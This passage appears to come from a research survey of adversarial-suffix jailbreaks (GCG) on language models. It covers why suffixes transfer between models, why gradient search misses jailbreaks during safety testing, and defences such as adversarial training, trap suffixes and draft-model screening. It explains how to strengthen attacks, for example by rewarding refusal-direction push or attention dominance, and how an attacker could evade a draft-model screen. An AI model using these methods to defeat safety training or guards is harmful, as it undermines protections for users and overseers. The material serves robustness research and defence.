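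The regression also accounts for differences in request difficulty and suffix strength that these features don't capture. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. Coefficients in brackets are not statistically significant. The last two columns are for suffixes tried on a different model.

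| Feature | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | (−0.18) | −1.26 | (−1.64) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | (−0.99) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | (1.59) |

Within every model, a larger push was associated with more success. By the fitted formula, one extra standard deviation of push raises the success probability of an otherwise average pair from 2.9% to 39% on Qwen, but only from 0.14% to 0.41% on Llama-3.2. The effect of the orthogonal shift is positive in some models and negative in others. On Qwen, the interaction between push and shift has a coefficient of −0.91, three times the size of the shift's own coefficient, although Ball and colleagues describe the interaction terms as small.

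Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, compared with 19 to 69% for the geometric features. With 990,000 pairs, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so these percentages are more informative than the significance tests.

A strong correlation with push is partly expected because the method for finding the refusal direction selects a direction that controls refusal. A suffix that stops a refusal will therefore probably reduce the activation along that direction. The result supports the view that suffixes act through this direction, but it doesn't explain why some suffixes have a larger push than others.

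The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, covering only two models with 9,900 pairs in each direction. Suffixes from Llama-3.2 tried on Qwen gave a pattern similar to Qwen's own. In the reverse direction, no feature had a significant effect. However, so few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama-3.2 that the regression had little variation to fit, so this null result doesn't count against the push explanation.

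If suffixes transfer because they push models away from refusal, a suffix works on both models when it pushes each one far enough. Each model has its own refusal direction, so a suffix that pushes the source model far may not do the same to the target.

### Changing the push on purpose

Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of intervention. First, they had Vicuna write ten new versions of each request and checked whether versions with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak. They were slightly harder, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so connectivity accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in jailbreak success. The rewording could also add a hypothetical setting, which might affect success in other ways.

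The more direct test added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2. For each of seven reward weights, including zero, it optimised 100 suffixes on each of 20 requests and tried every suffix on all 20. With a weight of zero, which is ordinary GCG, 552 of the 40,000 suffix-request pairs succeeded (1.4%). The best weight raised this to 855 (2.1%), and the two worst lowered it to about 1%.

Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the number of successful pairs from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 (1.5% to 2.7%). At the highest weight, only two pairs succeeded.

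Four of the six non-zero weights for push beat ordinary GCG, so the improvement probably isn't just luck in picking the best weight. But many pairs share a suffix, so the effective sample is much smaller than 40,000. For orthogonal shift, there were only 100 suffixes per weight. These interventions target universality in one model, so they don't test whether a larger push in one model makes a suffix work on another.

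### More than one direction

Later work suggests that models have more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions, called cones, in which every direction controls refusal. All the models tested had cones with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

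The orthogonal shift includes any movement at right angles to one chosen direction, so some of it may run along other refusal directions and some may have nothing to do with refusal. Such a mixture could explain why the effect of the shift differs between models, though nobody has tested this.

Researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaks hide the harm in a request from the model or only prevent the refusal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. A vector extracted from one type of jailbreak also helped block quite different types, which suggests a common mechanism. But *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. In that experiment, a jailbreak could suppress a model's refusal even though the model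 still represented the request as harmful.

Two prompts could both jailbreak a model by changing different parts of its computation. If a second model is vulnerable to only one of those changes, only one of the prompts will transfer.

### Models with similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for an explanation in the models instead of the prompts. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, they compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

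To measure similarity, they ran both models on the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour links that both models have) ÷ (neighbour links that either model has)

If the two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the union contains 150 links per prompt and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. A score of 0.5 requires about 67 shared neighbours per prompt. Two unrelated arrangements of the prompts would share about one neighbour per prompt.

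Angell and colleagues measured transfer with 10,329 prompts from an existing benchmark, which applies 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, and a judge scored each answer. A prompt's strength is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5.

They then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, they averaged the values for the two directions.

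No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but pairs with low similarity varied, and some had a high AUROC. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Angell and colleagues also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would on new models.

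AUROC doesn't measure how many prompts transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts jailbreak the target, the AUROC could still be near 1 if those 50 were the strongest on the source. The same jailbreaks tend to rank as strong on similar models, so the strongest prompts on one model are good candidates for the shared region.

Every model was tested with the same published strategies, none of which came from a search on the source model. The main result therefore gives little information about whether GCG, run on one model, finds prompts that also work on a similar one. A suffix optimised on one model can exploit that model's peculiarities rather than the common weaknesses that a general-purpose strategy may exploit.

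### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another, a process called distillation. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and from 5,120 of its own refusals, which helped preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

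The experiment used three pairs of models from different families. Distilling Gemma-2-27B into Qwen-2.5-14B increased similarity the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours per 100. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation.

Angell and colleagues also tested transfer with GCG. They removed the student's refusal direction, had the student answer each harmful request, and used that answer as GCG's target response. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better than those from the original students for all three pairs and at every threshold of source strength.

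This is the most direct interventional evidence that similarity affects the transfer of optimised suffixes. But distillation brings the student's wording, as well as its representations, closer to the teacher's, so the student's target responses may be ones that the teacher is more likely to give. Yang and colleagues' work on target responses suggests that this alone could improve transfer. One control would be to distil the student from an unrelated model and check whether transfer to the original teacher still rises.

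The transfer curves also didn't closely follow the similarity curves, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The 2026 version of the work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presents transfer as a consequence of aligned representations, a stronger claim than the GCG evidence supports.

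### Suffixes tried on fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuned copies of a model offer another test, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's representations relatively little. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of several chat models on five harmless datasets, such as coding and mathematics problems. They then used GCG to find jailbreak suffixes on the original models and tested them on the copies. Suffixes found on a copy's own original worked significantly better than those found on unrelated models.

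The table shows average success rates on the copies for 100 requests. The last column is for suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together.

| Original model | GCG run on the copy itself | GCG run on the original | GCG run on Llama-2 and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |

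Tan and colleagues count a transferred prompt as successful only if it jailbreaks both the original and the copy. The middle column is therefore the share of optimised prompts that lie in the shared region. That share is at most about half the direct success rate, so GCG often fails to find a prompt in the shared region even when the two models are closely related.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the original model's activations, whether a GCG prompt would work on a copy. They trained it on results from four copies and tested it on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was around 75% or higher from the 15th layer onwards. The classifier's negative examples may include prompts that failed on the original model, in which case part of this accuracy comes from recognising those failures.

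An attack that steers prompts in the direction the classifier associates with transfer succeeded on 63 to 89% of requests, averaged over the copies of each model. This suggests that the direction helps find transferable prompts. But the attack also replaces GCG's gradient search with an evolutionary one that can start from handwritten suffixes, so its advantage over GCG can't be attributed to steering alone.

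Closely related models don't always share jailbreaks. *Snare* reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and a copy fine-tuned as a defence. The defence trained the copy to change where suffix searches lead, while Tan and colleagues trained theirs on harmless tasks. The defence could have changed which prompts jailbreak the model without much effect on how it represents ordinary text. If so, a similarity score based on harmless prompts would not reflect the change.

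### Transfer without matching coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that two models can share every jailbreak prompt even if their activations look completely different. They consider a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

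(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so an attack that changes the input transfers perfectly. Adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which can be very different. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack of this kind on the first network has on average about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and half the time the effect has the opposite sign.

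Experiments with language models fit this distinction. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are free vectors placed in the model's input layer instead of text. These mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred consistently between copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned in different ways. GCG suffixes optimised on pairs of models that accept text and images transferred to other such models, although the success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100%. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models with the same underlying language model.

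This need not contradict the similarity explanation, because the two use different measures. Rotating all the activations changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so every prompt keeps the same neighbours. Angell and colleagues' measure would therefore give two rotated copies a similarity of 1. A matrix that also stretches some directions could change the neighbours without changing the outputs. The two models would then have low similarity but still share every text jailbreak. Similar representations may therefore make transfer more likely without being necessary for it, which fits the finding that some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC.

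### Suffixes that dominate the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* studied how suffixes affect the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Most of the experiments used the paper's 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised with GCG on a single request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to find which connections the attacks depend on. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so zeroing the attention from one group of tokens to another blocks the direct path between them. Blocking the path from the suffix to the final template tokens stops nearly all attacks, possibly because the suffix can no longer make the model open with "Sure". To test this explanation, they wrote the affirmative opening into the answer. For most suffixes, the knockout still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

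The reverse experiment, patching, tests whether restoring the path is enough to make an attack succeed. For 300 requests, the experiment copied the attention output at the final template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two experiments are strong causal evidence that GCG suffixes work through these few tokens.

To measure how much a suffix contributes there, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output y at the last template token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. The dominance score of the suffix is

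D = (y_suffix · y) ÷ ‖y‖²

The scores of all parts add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 0), the total is (4, 2) and the scores are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other text put in the same place, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request's contribution shrank.

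More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55, among the highest of any layer. The relationship also held when dominance was measured only on requests that the model refused, so dominance isn't simply a by-product of the jailbreak succeeding.

To increase this dominance, they then added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix, which made the suffixes more universal. To reduce it as a defence, they weakened the highest-weighted 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. This made a collection of GCG attacks much less successful, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points at most.

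| Model | Requests jailbroken per suffix, GCG | With reward for attention | Success of GCG attacks, no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

Dominance may also help explain the push away from refusal. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) in Qwen-1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. If this holds for other suffixes, dominance and push are successive steps of the same process.

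In all their experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured success within one model at a time. The defence worked on three models, so those models have a similar weakness, but the same suffix may not exploit it in each of them, because how much attention a suffix attracts depends on the model's weights and template. Suffixes from this collection sometimes worked on GPT-4o, but Rajput and Subramanyam did not check whether the ones with the highest dominance were the ones that transferred.

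### How the explanations fit the known cases

The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama-3.2. A difference in how much push each model needs could explain it. Suppose a strict purple model needs a push of 3 before it says the word, a lax one needs a push of 1, and each suffix pushes both models equally. Any suffix that jailbreaks the strict model also jailbreaks the lax one, but a suffix with a push of 2 works only on the lax one. Real models don't react equally to the same suffix, and no one has measured such thresholds, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

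Similarity also cannot explain why two attacks transfer differently between the same pair of models, as when Yang and colleagues' guided attack transferred much better than GCG. Angell and colleagues' explanation may still account for this difference, because it also includes how strong a prompt is on the source model, and the guided attack was much stronger there. The similarity of two models may affect how large the shared region is, while push and dominance may affect which prompts fall inside it.

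Meade and colleagues found no transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, an apparent counterexample because the two models belong to the same family. However, they had few strong suffixes from Llama-2-13B to try on Llama-2-7B. The failure from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B is harder to explain, but nobody has reported the similarity score for this pair.

A direct comparison would take suffixes that work on a source model and measure their push and dominance there, without using the target models' activations. Researchers could then try the suffixes on several independently developed models and check whether push, dominance or model similarity best predicts which suffixes work. Tan and colleagues' classifier comes closest to such a test, but they applied it only to fine-tuned copies of the source model.

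## What gradient search leaves unfound in safety tests

When GCG fails to jailbreak a model, the tester still has to work out why. The model may have few or no jailbreak prompts, which is the only explanation that would mean it is robust. It may instead have many that the search did not reach, or the search may have come across working prompts and dropped them because its objective scored them badly.

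### What a failed search can mean

The tester can start by checking the final loss. If the loss is low and the model still refuses, the search minimized its objective, so the problem is the objective. If the loss is high, either the search got stuck or there was nothing to find, and the tester can't tell which from the loss alone.

A prompt that is known to work can help explain why GCG failed. Suppose GCG fails on a purple model and ends with a loss of 4.0, but a human tester finds a prompt that makes the model output the word. The tester can compute GCG's loss on that prompt. If it is 7.1, GCG would have rejected the prompt even after reaching it. If it is 1.5, GCG would have kept the prompt over its own result, so either the search procedure missed it or the limits on length and position ruled it out.

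| Result of the run | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss, but the model refuses | The objective rewards prompts that don't work | Judge the answers to saved candidates, or change the objective |
| High loss, and a known jailbreak has a lower loss | The search missed it | Use more restarts, another optimiser or another prompt format |
| High loss, and a known jailbreak has a higher loss | The objective excludes it | Change the objective |
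| High loss, and no method finds a jailbreak | Few jailbreaks exist, or every method misses them | Try stronger and more varied attacks |

Gradient search can also miss jailbreaks because of how it is set up, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 to avoid the word "purple" even when a prompt included a GCG suffix, and the model resisted further GCG runs that used the chat template from training. When they removed the template during the search, GCG found suffixes with which the model avoided the word in only 7.7% of its answers.

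*Claudini* (2026) tests the search procedure more cleanly because it holds the target response, suffix length and computing budget fixed. AI coding agents received 33 published attack algorithms and wrote new ones, mostly by recombining and tuning the old ones. In one test, the attacks had to make the safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B label harmful requests as safe. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests and the best new one on 80%, so at least 13 requests had a working suffix that the published method missed.

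The agents also improved attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data a model reads. The best earlier method succeeded on 82% of 50 tasks, even after its settings were tuned automatically. The agents' best methods succeeded on all 50, although they were developed on other models.

The agents developed these methods on a task that is useful for checking any optimiser. The optimiser must find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A solution should exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest published method still had an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, or 2.45 after tuning. The best method from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Only GPT-5.5 used the easy solution, starting its search from the target itself, which cut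 the loss to 0.04.

Before a safety test, a tester can run a similar check by testing whether the search can elicit a harmless phrase that the model doesn't refuse to say. If the search can't do even that, its failure on "Purple" is weak evidence about the model.

### Other attacks on the same requests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt.

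On RPO, GCG succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests. An attacking language model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. Success rates like these set limits on the overlap, even when a paper doesn't list the requests that each attack broke. If two attacks break shares a and b of the same requests, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share broken by both ≤ min(a, b)

Assuming the two attacks were tested on the same requests, the share broken by both was between 94 and 96%. The attacking model alone broke 2 to 4%, and GCG alone broke at most 2%. So GCG left very few requests unbroken, though the two attacks may have found different prompts. The published example from the attacking model is a readable fictional scenario.

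In the REINFORCE experiments, GCG succeeded on only 2% of HarmBench requests to a Llama-3 model defended with circuit breakers, or 23% with the REINFORCE objective. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against the same defence. The two papers may have used different requests and model versions, but a gap this large suggests that GCG's failure had little to do with a shortage of jailbreak prompts.

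In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used HarmBench to compare more kinds of attack. The table gives success rates for five distilled DeepSeek models. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request. The TAP prompts came from attacks on another model, and the human-written prompts came from a fixed collection.

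| Model size | Request alone | GCG | PAIR | TAP, transferred | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 27.8% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 30.9% | 50.9% | 39.1% |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 33.0% | 47.5% | 41.6% |
| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 34.4% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 52.8% | 41.2% |

These models often answered harmful requests without any attack, and GCG raised the success rate by more than about three points only on the largest. On the 14B model, GCG succeeded less often than the plain requests, so at least 5.7% of the requests succeeded on their own but failed with a GCG suffix. TAP broke at least 14.1% of the requests that GCG did not. On the 32B model, the two attacks together broke between 55% and 100% of the requests, because their overlap could be as small as 8%.

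The figures need some caution because, in the same paper, the rates for transferred GCG on these five models exactly match those for direct TAP, and each GPT-4 model has the same rate for transferred GCG as for PAIR. At least some of those columns are probably wrong, so the table above leaves out transferred GCG and direct TAP.

A fixed collection of human prompts is also a poor substitute for human testers. On GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, the collected prompts succeeded 2.6% of the time, while the plain requests succeeded 9.7% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants broke every one of a selected set of prompt-injection scenarios, while an automated search guided by a language model broke 69%.

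That search used no gradients, so the result shows the limits of automated attacks more generally. The humans also made a great many attempts. Against the MELON defence, at most 2.4% of their individual submissions succeeded on any of the six models tested.

Multi-turn attacks spread a request over several messages. GCG usually optimises a single message and so does not search such conversations. Wu and colleagues cite a multi-turn attack with near-perfect success on DeepSeek-R1 but did not include one in their comparison, so their results do not show how many requests would succeed only when spread over several messages.

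### Training on the prompts that GCG finds

Developers can train a model on the results of a search, which is called adversarial training. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tried this on models that already avoided the word "purple" on ordinary questions. They collected ten GCG suffixes per model, attached one of them to half of the training questions, and trained the models further. They then tested ten new suffixes, optimised on the models before this extra training, and the models avoided the word every time.

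But when Kim and colleagues ran GCG again on the newly trained models, it found suffixes that lowered the rate at which the models avoided the word to 8.7% or less. The search took even more computation than before, and on one model it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The training had blocked suffixes like the old ones and made the remaining ones harder to find, but many still worked.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) repeated the cycle of attack and training many times in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. The loss therefore measures almost exactly what the attacker wants, and there is no fixed target wording that would exclude prompts that work.

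Each round of adversarial training ran GCG against the current model on 200 more examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and clean examples. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. The training also protected against BEAST, a suffix attack that doesn't use gradients, but this was an easy test because BEAST is weaker than GCG.

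Moving the adversarial tokens made the attack harder to defend against. When the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the tokens at the front, no model of any size was reliably protected, although this test was run only once for each model because it takes a lot of compute.

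Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, so the attacker has the advantage if both sides double their computation. Larger models took more computation to attack after this training, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

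The evidence on chatbots is similar, though they may behave differently. Fu and colleagues found that training on GCG suffixes only partly protected against PAIR's rewritten requests. Nasr and colleagues also broke Meta-SecAlign, raising the attack success rate from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with their adapted search. Citing research on image classifiers, they argue that adversarial training works only if it keeps generating new attacks against the current model, and that even then it protects only against attacks of the same kind. Howe and colleagues generated new attacks in every round, and their front-position result fits the claim that protection is this narrow.

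### Defences that mislead the search

*Snare*, the defence based on trap suffixes, makes the search itself less useful. The defender picks 100 suffixes made of rare tokens and fine-tunes the model so that attacks tend to move towards them. One part of the training loss acts directly on GCG's shortlist:

max(0, G(v*) − min G(v) + δ)

G(v) is the gradient's estimate of how swapping in token v would change the attacker's loss, v* is a trap token, and the minimum is over all other tokens. The term is zero only when the trap token has a better estimate than every other token by at least δ, in which case GCG is likely to shortlist it.

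Another part trains the model to answer trap suffixes with harmless text that contains no refusal. A purple model, for example, might answer "a lovely blend". An attack that stops as soon as the refusal phrases disappear would wrongly record this as a success.

The paper reports that the average success rate of five attacks on three models fell from 53% to 1%. But it counts a jailbreak as a success only if the prompt contains no trap tokens, on the grounds that the defender can trace prompts that do. The table counts all jailbreaks. Each row covers 300 attempts, and the first column of figures is calculated from the published rates.

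| Attack | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with it | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 4 |
| Probe sampling, a faster GCG | 91 | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN, an evolutionary search | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| Random search with a handwritten template | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| Guided attack by Yang and colleagues | 208 | 91 | 91 |

In total, the model gave a harmful answer in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, which is a large improvement on 53% but still above 1%. The guided attack worked in 30% of its attempts, and its reported success rate is zero only because all 91 prompts contained trap tokens.

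Blocking every traced prompt would also block some ordinary text, because the defence flags any prompt that contains even one trap token. On Vicuna-13B, at least a tenth of the ordinary texts in the paper's own sample would be flagged.

Such a defence may hide successful prompts without removing them. It trains the model to send GCG in the wrong direction, so a failed GCG run is now weak evidence about the feasible region. Some evidence does suggest that the defence removes successful prompts. Suffixes optimised on the undefended models stopped working on the defended ones, and random search, which doesn't follow gradients, found 15 jailbreaks, down from 256. However, the training and the tests both used requests from the same benchmark of 100, so the improvement may be smaller on other requests.

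The paper answers the objection with adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence. Even when GCG avoided all 100 trap suffixes, it succeeded on none of 25 requests to Qwen-2.5-7B. Running it for up to 4,000 steps did not help either. The paper attributes these failures to the fine-tuning, which creates misleading local minima where the search gets stuck.

That explanation partly supports the objection, because a search that gets stuck may miss working prompts. The test is also small. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on only 16% of requests in a sample of this size, and zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. A harder test would ban the trap tokens from the guided attack, which produced most of the remaining jailbreaks. If those prompts also work without trap tokens, the defender can't trace them. The adaptive tests used only GCG,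 and the paper excludes attacks that rely on meaning or don't search step by step.

A tester could check the objection more directly by collecting jailbreak prompts before the fine-tuning, both from human testers and from attacks that rewrite prompts. The tester would then try the same prompts after the fine-tuning, on requests that the training did not include. The result wouldn't depend on whether a new search gets stuck.

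### Screening prompts with small models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses transfer, usually a problem for defenders, to detect attacks. Many chatbots have a guard, a separate model that checks for harmful content. A guard that reads only the prompt takes little compute but misses many attacks. In one test, Llama Guard 2 detected only 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model has to write that answer first.

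In the new design, small draft models answer the prompt before the large model sees it. An existing guard then checks the prompt together with these drafts and blocks it if the drafts look harmful. This depends on jailbreaks transferring from large models to small ones, so Cai and colleagues tested that first. They generated 30,000 prompts with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against three large models and collected 4.23 million answers from six small ones, with 125 million to about one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts still helped separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

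On average, the design reduced the share of missed GCG and AutoDAN prompts by 32.4% compared with the guard that read only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with the guard that read the large model's answer. It also reduced response time by 97% compared with the answer-reading guard. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. The reduction in misses varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 and 45 points, so the design probably did worse than the answer-reading guard in some settings.

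This works for GCG even though its suffixes often fail on other models. One possible reason is that the smallest models have weak safety training and may answer the harmful request even if the suffix has no effect on them. The draft would then reveal what the request is about, which is all the guard needs.

An attacker who knows about the screen could look for prompts outside the two models' shared region, which work on the large model but produce harmless drafts. If 80% of a purple model's jailbreak prompts also make the draft model output the word, the screen can stop those, but the attacker could search for the other 20% by penalising the word in the drafts. Using several different draft models would leave the attacker fewer prompts to find, but it would require more computation for every user's request.
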